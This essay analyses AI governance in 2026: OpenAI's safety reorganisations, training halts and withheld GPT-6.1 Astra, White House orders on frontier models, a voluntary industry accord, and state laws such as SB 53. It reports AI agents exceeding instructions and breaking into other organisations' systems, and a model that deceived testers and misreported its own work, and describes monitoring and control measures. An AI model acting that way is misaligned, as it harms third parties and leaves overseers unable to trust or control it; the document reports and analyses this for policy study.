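In March 2026 Altman gave up direct oversight of safety and security. Four months later Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, told staff he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Gizmodo notes that Joshua Achiam, the former leader of another safety team, had resigned days before.

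| Date | Team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Dissolved after both leaders resigned |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness, on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | Split up when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Disbanded after 16 months; Achiam became "chief futurist" |
| July 2026 | Safety systems | Moved under the vice-president of research and safety |
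| End of July 2026 | Preparedness, on catastrophic risks | Work divided by subject; OpenAI denies disbanding the team |

The last entry relies on a Financial Times report. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that different senior staff became responsible for biological risk and for hacking, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, and that its research leaders in hacking, in biology and chemistry, and in AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Both sides agree on how the work was divided, but they disagree about whether a team remains. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. That matters if dangers interact, for example if a model's skill at improving AI also makes it better at hacking. Jain could still combine the findings, but would have to do so alongside other duties.

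OpenAI argues that integration makes safety work stronger. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes Chen's memo, in which he wrote that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Safety staff who first see a model just before release can ask for a delay or a filter, but they can do little to change how the company trained it. If they help design the training, they can deal with a tendency to deceive while it is still easy to correct.

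Critics cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reply that a safety team inside research is less independent and less able to delay or block a product. Glaese is now responsible for both improving models and judging whether they are safe. When those duties conflict, she can settle the matter before anyone outside her organisation hears of it. If safety and research reported to different executives, a disagreement would be more likely to reach the chief executive.

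Chen is convincing about where problems arise, and the critics about who should be able to block a release. OpenAI could act on both arguments by putting safety researchers in the training teams and giving the decision on release to somebody who isn't responsible for progress. The Safety and Security Committee might make that decision, provided it learns of problems early enough.

Monitoring had also been incomplete before the merger, when Heidecke ran a separate safety organisation. In August 2026 OpenAI admitted that it had focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not covered all training that involved tools.

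### Brockman's larger role

Brockman, who returned to OpenAI with Altman in 2023, gained the most from the 2026 changes. He already supervised the company's data centre construction, and in the spring he formally took over product strategy after covering for Fidji Simo during her medical leave. The Indian Express's *OpenAI looks to bring ChatGPT, Codex under one product team* quotes his memo to staff about wanting "to win across both consumer and enterprise" and links the change to pressure from Anthropic and Google.

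By August, Brockman was running day-to-day operations while Altman remained chief executive, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that Brockman told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that month that her time at OpenAI was ending. By November the head of computing also reported to Brockman, according to India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15*, which lists the safety lead David Robinson among the year's other departures.

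This is a leadership change even though the chief executive stayed the same. The person with the most control over OpenAI's products and chips now also has the most to gain from releasing models quickly. If such changes determined how a company behaves, OpenAI should have become less willing to stop work in the second half of 2026.

### The halts and the withheld model

OpenAI became more willing to be open about safety problems and to hold back its work. From July onwards, it disclosed a series of incidents in which its models had acted beyond their instructions, sometimes gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It also halted some of its work twice and withheld a finished model.

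OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first halt. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each type of work before allowing that type to resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

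OpenAI gave two reasons, the incident and early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". A written promise may therefore have affected what the company did, even though Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause six months earlier. OpenAI also did not use the clause that lets it relax its requirements when a rival is careless. But it paused only part of the development, continuing some Astra work under stricter security, and it unveiled GPT-6 Astra in September.

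Under the new safeguards, automated detectors monitor the models' activity during training and testing with tools, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The Superalignment promise was also 20%, but of a much broader total, and this time the spending protects work that the company wants to continue.

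Anthropic told reporters in response that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was a bold claim so soon after Anthropic had disclosed Claude's hacks, and the company later chose a delay of its own.

The September halt was shorter, lasting less than a week. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models within hours of disclosing that it was reviewing its agents' conduct on government websites. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes the halt to a separate incident inside the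 company in September. Training resumed on 1 October. Later in October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

During this second halt, OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

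The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for developers, when losing a product was especially awkward. The loss was smaller because the company had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models that month and had more on the way (Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). There was also a commercial reason to withhold the model, since one that misreports its own work is a poor product for businesses. Even so, OpenAI found the problem itself and gave up a planned launch because of it, which is what a safety process is supposed to achieve.

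### People, money, incidents and more capable models

The halts are the easiest to explain. The first began immediately after an incident, the second began soon after new incidents, and OpenAI gave the incidents and Astra's abilities as its reasons. The changes of personnel would have suggested less caution, since safety had just lost its separate reporting line and the head of products had gained power. Anthropic also slowed down in 2026, although its chief executive did not change, which is what one would expect if more capable models led both companies to slow down. The incidents raised *b* in the earlier inequality, because they gave customers and officials obvious reasons to care about how OpenAI trained its models.

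GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour in tests explains OpenAI's decision to withhold it better than any change of leader does. The decision is also evidence against critics' fear that a safety team inside research could not stop a release, although one case cannot show that the new structure stops as many releases as a separate team would have. OpenAI has not made clear who made the decision. If Altman or Brockman made it alone, a different leader might have released the model, but if Jain's team had enough authority to insist on withholding it, the result would depend less on who runs the company.

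The reorganisations of 2026 seem to have more to do with money and speed than with a new attitude to safety. Chen cited shorter release cycles, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was streamlining before a stock market listing. Ryan, in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, describes a similar reorganisation of the robotics team, which did not work on safety. Its researchers moved under Chen and its applied staff under Brockman. The planned listing could also encourage caution, because another break-in would alarm investors and 42 state attorneys general were already investigating the company.

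Individual leaders mattered most in the decline of long-term safety research in 2023 and 2024. The Superalignment team depended on two leaders, and OpenAI dissolved it within days of their departure. No incident or new model capability explains why the company gave up on a four-year programme after ten months. The team was short of chips for financial reasons, and the failed dismissal of Sam Altman helps to explain why nobody senior enough was left to defend it.

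Research of that kind is more vulnerable to a change of leader than the precautions of 2026 are, because it brings no immediate benefit and cutting it causes no visible failure. If Brockman cut the new monitoring to save its 20% overhead, another incident might soon make him regret it. But a leader who cuts research on controlling much more capable models may face no consequences until those models exist.

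## The White House's turn toward oversight in 2026 under the same president

New model abilities and incidents seem to have changed OpenAI's conduct in 2026 more than its leadership reshuffles did. The White House also changed course that year, without a change of president. Trump had cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, but in June 2026 he signed an order asking developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Ten days later, his commerce secretary forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

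### What Mythos could do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. By early June Anthropic said the model had found thousands of these flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), while Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* puts the number in the tens of thousands.

An attacker who learns of a software flaw still has to build a working attack, which gives defenders time to fix the flaw. Mythos could do much of that building itself, which left defenders less time. It could help defenders just as well if they got it first. Much of the administration's work over the next few months therefore concerned who would get such a model first.

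Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, feared that AI-led attacks could severely disrupt the banking system, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Banks depend on one another for payments, so an attack on a few large ones could cause a financial crisis. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly deploying the model that same month.

### Two orders in twelve days

The main opponent of tighter oversight was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's first "AI czar", an informal title for the adviser who coordinates AI policy. Sacks left that post in March but kept advising the president. A White House team had spent months negotiating a plan for more oversight and consulting executives across the industry. The team had an order ready for Trump to sign on 21 May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had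 already invited top AI executives to the ceremony.

Trump rejected the draft a few hours beforehand. He said publicly that he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Unnamed people told the Journal that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had told others that Sacks talked the president out of it in a last-minute call, and that the decision surprised and displeased both her and Bessent. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, also mentions reports that Sacks was behind the reversal.

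On 2 June Trump privately signed an almost identical order. The main difference was that the government would get a model up to 30 days before its release to other partners, instead of up to 90. Mowshowitz, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, points out that 90 days is longer than a product cycle. He also quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who called the cut a very small concession and the order a "fairly major win for the safety contingent". The Journal article carried by Hindustan Times described the order as a win for Bessent and for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Sacks had apparently managed to delay the order by twelve days and shorten the review, but not to stop it.

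### What the June order asks for

Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design, among other things, a set of classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. The tests were to include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are above it.

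The other was a voluntary process for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing will count as covered. If it will, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets the model. The company and the government also choose "trusted partners" together, who get early access so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

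Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warns that the real delay can exceed 30 days, because the public release normally comes after the partners have had access. Neil Chilson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, noted that the order sets no firm deadline either for deciding whether a model is covered or for the government's advice on partners. He feared that officials could use these gaps to favor some companies over others.

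The order also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. If AI finds thousands of flaws at once, software maintainers cannot fix them all immediately, so someone has to confirm which are real and decide which are urgent.

Biden's order required reports on several kinds of danger. Under Trump's order, the government asks for the model itself, but compliance is voluntary and the tests cover only hacking. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Austin and Barsky (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, note that it gave the NSA and the Treasury central roles. The Commerce Department, which houses the US testing centre, got only a consulting role.

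Ball still thought the order was a mistake, partly because most people who train models have no security clearance and might not be able to find out whether the rules covered their own work. He also could not see what intelligence agencies would do in 30 days to make a model safer. Even if they did not make it safer, the partners could use the 30 days to repair their systems before attackers got a similar model.

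### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On Friday 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. The rule applied even to foreign employees of American companies and to cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

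Americans could in theory keep using the models. But Anthropic had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality, and some of the people who built and maintained the models were foreign, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* points out. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day.

Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Lutnick's letter relied on rules about military-intelligence uses abroad and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The letter did not mention cybersecurity, which seems to have been the immediate concern. According to Journal reporting cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with the White House. Anthropic understood that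 officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The company replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that Fable was no riskier than models already on sale. Others blamed Anthropic's decision to share a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission, or its feud with the Pentagon.

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export law unprecedented because Lutnick applied technology-transfer rules to the mere use of a model. The Commerce Department had taken nearly the opposite position a year earlier. According to Just Security, it announced then that it would scrap a Biden-era export rule on AI, saying the rule would have stifled innovation.

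On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted its directive on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in the second half of July Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions. If the directive had been lifted, as Chatham House says, that limit may have been Anthropic's own choice or the result of an informal understanding.

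The additional safeguards suggest that the jailbreak was a real reason for the controls, since better safeguards would not have helped Anthropic if officials had only wanted to punish it. The letter's severity is harder to explain. Officials could have asked for better safeguards before threatening prosecution, but the Pentagon dispute may have made them less patient.

The episode was also awkward for Anthropic because Amodei had argued that same month that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, "in light of third-party assessment" and with protection against favouritism. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, remarked that Amodei presumably did not have a "standardless export letter" in mind.

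### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable was still off the market. At the government's request, it released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the delay showed that the government was not singling out Anthropic. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

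A rough calculation shows why a company might agree to wait. Suppose that each day without a full release costs a company the same amount of money. Waiting as OpenAI did means about 14 such days, and a shutdown like Anthropic's means 19. Counting only those days, a company should wait only if it thinks that refusing would bring at least a 14/19, or 74%, chance of a shutdown. The real threshold is lower, because OpenAI could serve some customers while it waited, and a shutdown disrupts customers who have already built products on the model. The threat of prosecution lowers it further.

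Critics across the political spectrum called the result licensing. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a paper from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together did, because the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Mowshowitz had predicted when the order was released that developers would take part if they knew what was good for them. Conner also notes that Biden's order, which Trump had called dangerous, imposed much less.

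The text of the order supports the administration's position, and OpenAI received a request rather than a command. BGR considered a voluntary framework a workable starting point. But under a licence, a company normally has to ask first, officials can refuse, and going ahead anyway brings a penalty. Anthropic faced a penalty only after its release. OpenAI waited for approval before its full release and faced no known penalty. A third developer that had watched both cases would have had good reason to ask permission.

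In one respect this was worse for companies than ordinary licensing, because they could not see the standard. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government may reasonably review models before release, but objects that officials were relying on discretion, when a proper process has published thresholds and time limits. Published export rules have long specified the strength of encryption they cover while keeping the government's methods secret, and she suggests doing the same for AI.

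The administration instead kept its framework private. It finished the framework in early August and reviewed it with the large developers on 4 August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The order had classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework, so observers expected to read it. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

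Secrecy helps large developers more than small ones because the large ones took part in the discussions. After two months of shifting policy, some people in an industry that had strongly backed Trump missed Biden's approach, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Officials also kept using their influence over releases, and in September they reportedly asked for new models to be kept from Britain.

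### The accord of 29 September

The administration responded differently to the summer's break-ins by AI agents. On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting, but their companies are not among the six.

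The text fills a single page. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* sets out the four measures, under which each company is to:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models from breaking into computer systems "in unintended ways";
2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
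3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
4. give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this, receiving the reports and making sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor that suits it, and two companies could both report success after very different checks. None of the four measures has a deadline, requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, or identifies a danger that would oblige the company to stop.

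Nobody can penalise a company for ignoring the accord. According to the Associated Press, Trump told reporters that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. The accord does say that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Under the earlier inequality, a credible hint of future regulation would keep *p* above zero and give companies a reason to comply. This hint was not very credible, because Trump had promised that morning not to limit AI development.

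Among the signatories, Amodei had been calling for a slowdown, while Huang and Zuckerberg had played down the danger of runaway AI. The accord set no limit on the pace of development, which probably made it easier for all of them to sign. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks celebrated the companies for "accepting responsibility".

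### The accord beside the 2023 promises

The accord covers fewer subjects than the promises that Biden's White House collected, but it goes further on who checks the companies.

| Subject | Promises of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Testing by staff and outside experts | Monitoring in training and deployment |
| Models that break into other systems | Tests of hacking skill | Controls to prevent unintended access |
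| Checks on the company's own controls | No general promise | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |
| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | Meetings between companies on standards |
| Protecting model weights | Promised | Not mentioned |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | Promised | Not mentioned |
| Marking AI-made sound and images | Promised | Not mentioned |
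| Public reports on major models | Promised | Not mentioned; reports go to the board committee |
| Research on discrimination and privacy | Promised | Not mentioned |
| AI for problems such as cancer | Promised | Not mentioned |
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | Six |
| End date | When similar regulations take effect | None given |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | None |

Under the accord, outside experts assess whether a company's controls work, whereas in 2023 they were to look for dangers in a model. Assessing controls may reveal weaknesses that tests of a finished model would miss. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the model involved, so checks during training matter more than they did in 2023.

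The second measure also responds to a real problem. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began to hack outside systems, according to Basu. A team with the power to insist on repairs might have prevented some of the hacking. But the accord lets each company's leaders decide how much power the team gets.

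The accord contains no promise to publish, and outsiders lose most from that omission. They could score companies on the 2023 promises because several of them concerned public information. A company could keep all of the accord's four promises without customers or legislators learning anything about the results. The accord neither cancels nor renews the 2023 promises. Only the accord applies to xAI, which never publicly joined the 2023 group.

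By December OpenAI and Anthropic were working with outside evaluators, in line with the third measure. But both companies had promised to do so on 12 September, seventeen days before the signing, so the accord probably did not cause it. OpenAI also already had an independent safety committee. A new auditor or board committee at a company that had not planned one, such as xAI or Meta, would be better evidence of the accord's effect.

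### A task force led by the intelligence chief

Trump had also spoken of a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But on 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal agencies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. He is a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), has no background in the technology industry.

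Bessent and Vice President JD Vance are also members of the force, Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is a member as well. The force reports to Trump and Wiles. It has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. It will also examine how companies report break-ins and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

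Trump's choice of an intelligence chief for work that a venture capitalist used to do suggests that security had become more important. But Clayton's first public argument was close to Sacks's. He said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the country deal with AI's dangers. His remarks gave developers little indication of whether to expect stricter reviews. Before Trump chose anyone, Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, described the plan for a new czar as an attempt to smooth over bad publicity.

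### Abilities, advisers and voters

Models' new abilities best explain the June order. The order covers only testing for hacking, puts the NSA in charge of the threshold and has the Treasury coordinate repairs, as one would expect from officials frightened by Mythos. A legal commentary on Mondaq also identifies new models as the catalyst. Britain is a useful comparison because Andy Burnham became much more concerned about AI between July and November without any of Trump's advisers around him.

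The debate in Washington may have begun before Mythos, though, and the model probably strengthened one side of it. The White House team had reportedly been negotiating for months by 21 May, and A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* also describes months of argument inside the administration. Anthropic had announced Mythos at most seven weeks before the planned signing.

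The balance among advisers explains the timing and some of the terms. Sacks left his post as czar in March but could apparently still get an order cancelled in May. No new model is known to have changed the situation in the twelve days between the cancellation and the signing, so the reversal probably resulted from pressure by Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross. Jassy's reported part in the June letter suggests that a well-placed executive could influence policy too. If Sacks had won completely, there would have been no order, but the government would still have had to decide what to do about Mythos. Lutnick could have sent his letter without the order because it relied on older export rules.

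Public opinion explains the accord better than it explains the order. Trump signed the order in private and his officials withheld the framework, which was unlikely to win votes. But he published the accord on social media five weeks before the midterm elections, then took questions for half an hour on the White House driveway with the executives behind him. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought that slowing AI development would be good. Local opposition to data centres was also a problem for Republican candidates, and Trump used the occasion to promise that the companies would make large contributions to nearby communities.

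The break-ins over the summer would have called for some response even without an election, and the accord's clause on unintended access clearly refers to them. Voters may have influenced the accord's form more than its subject. Donors may have done the same, since AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump group, and the industry preferred to police itself.

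The White House's turn toward oversight in 2026 took a model off the market within weeks and delayed another company's release, even though Trump was still president. Neither Biden's order nor Trump's decision to revoke it had taken a model off the market. A developer that planned its releases in January 2025 around Trump's dislike of regulation would have been right until June 2026, but badly wrong after that.

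## Legislatures and laws that outlast a change of leader

Three American states have passed laws that bind frontier developers no matter who runs the company or the White House. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the only one companies have had to follow so far. Its terms draw heavily on an earlier bill that failed.

### One governor and two bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as having a lighter touch than SB 1047.

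| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Some set by the law | Those in the company's own published framework |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Liability | New liability for harm caused by AI | Penalties for breaking the law's own rules |
| Cloud computing companies | Would have to check who their customers are | No duties |
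| Outside audits | Included | Removed before the final vote |
| State oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Reports to the Office of Emergency Services |

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power rather than by the danger they posed. He wrote that a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give people a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

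SB 53 does not address the first objection, since it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Its lighter demands better explain why Newsom signed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry, and SB 53 left out the parts of the vetoed bill that critics had attacked most. Newsom had also commissioned an expert report after the veto, which let him present the new law as a response to evidence.

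Trump's return may also have helped SB 53 become law. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office blamed the federal government for failing to pass a sensible AI policy. But Congress had not passed one under Biden either.

Newsom had vetoed a requirement that dangerous models have a "kill switch", but he returned to the idea in September 2026. After that summer's break-ins by AI agents, he ordered state agencies to study how to require one, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the recommendations he published on 18 November. The state would set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and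 use, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

Newsom was governor throughout, so the incidents explain his shift better than any change of leader, although his likely run for president in 2028 may also have influenced him. His term ends in January 2027, and his successor will have to decide what to do with most of the recommendations.

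### How a promise becomes a duty

Before California passed SB 53, a company that broke a commitment in its safety framework risked only criticism. The law requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If a developer breaks a commitment in its framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

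The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators, and handles models that only its staff can use. But the law does not limit how dangerous a model may be or specify which safeguards are good enough. If the company weakens its framework in any important way, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A new chief executive could therefore raise a danger threshold immediately, but could not legally hide the change for longer than that.

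Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

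Under SB 53, a large developer must let employees who work on safety incidents report dangers anonymously inside the company. It must share those reports at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. A board can thus learn of a safety problem even if the chief executive doesn't want it to. This addresses a problem that OpenAI's directors had in 2023, when they felt they could not rely on what Sam Altman told them.

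New York's RAISE Act copies most of these duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text from the New York State Senate gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office, funded by large developers, within the state's Department of Financial Services. A large developer must file a statement with this office identifying itself and its main owners before it can operate a frontier model in New York. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands.

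Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers' compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit and framework duties begin on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

### What SB 53 has changed so far

The penalties are small. One violation would cost a company just above California's revenue threshold at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and it would cost the largest developers a far smaller share. Any deterrent effect probably comes from the publicity of a lawsuit and from employees who can report a violation without fear of retaliation.

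The first alleged breach also revealed a weakness in the law's design. Because the law enforces whatever a company writes in its framework, it gives the company's lawyers a reason to write less or to write vaguely. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".

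Anthropic's promise to pause was in its voluntary policy rather than its legally required framework. Even if the promise had been in the framework, SB 53 would have done little to prevent the company from dropping it, because the law only requires a company to announce and explain such a change, and Anthropic did both.

SB 53 also seems to have required little reporting of the summer's break-ins. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that companies must report only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers usually does neither. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents publicly, though probably not because of the law. Newsom asked his agencies to recommend a broader definition of reportable incidents that would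 cover such cases.

### Statutes can move too

A legislature can weaken a law before it takes effect. New York's original version of the RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended version cut both maximums by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Hochul was governor when New York adopted both versions.

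Colorado retreated further. Its 2024 law aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement in April 2026. In May, Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the original law, signed a narrower replacement. It requires companies to notify people and let them appeal, but the law firm Faegre Drinker describes the burden on companies as substantially lighter. The change of president may well have contributed, since the federal government backed the lawsuit, but Polis had doubts about the original law from the start and the lawsuit was only one source of pressure.

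The European Union's AI Act shows how a law's deadlines can change while its basic structure stays in place. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. The start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone the duties on companies that make general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. These duties matter more to frontier developers and include documenting how a model works and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing serious risks.

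Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission when it proposed both the AI Act in 2021 and the delay in November 2025, so a change of president cannot explain the delay. Her second term put more emphasis on competitiveness, which made the Commission readier to listen to companies that complained about the burden. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were also late, which made it hard for companies to show that they met them. The shift in priorities probably explains why the Commission also wanted to simplify the law, but the missing standards would have made some delay hard to avoid.

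### Washington's attempts to displace state laws

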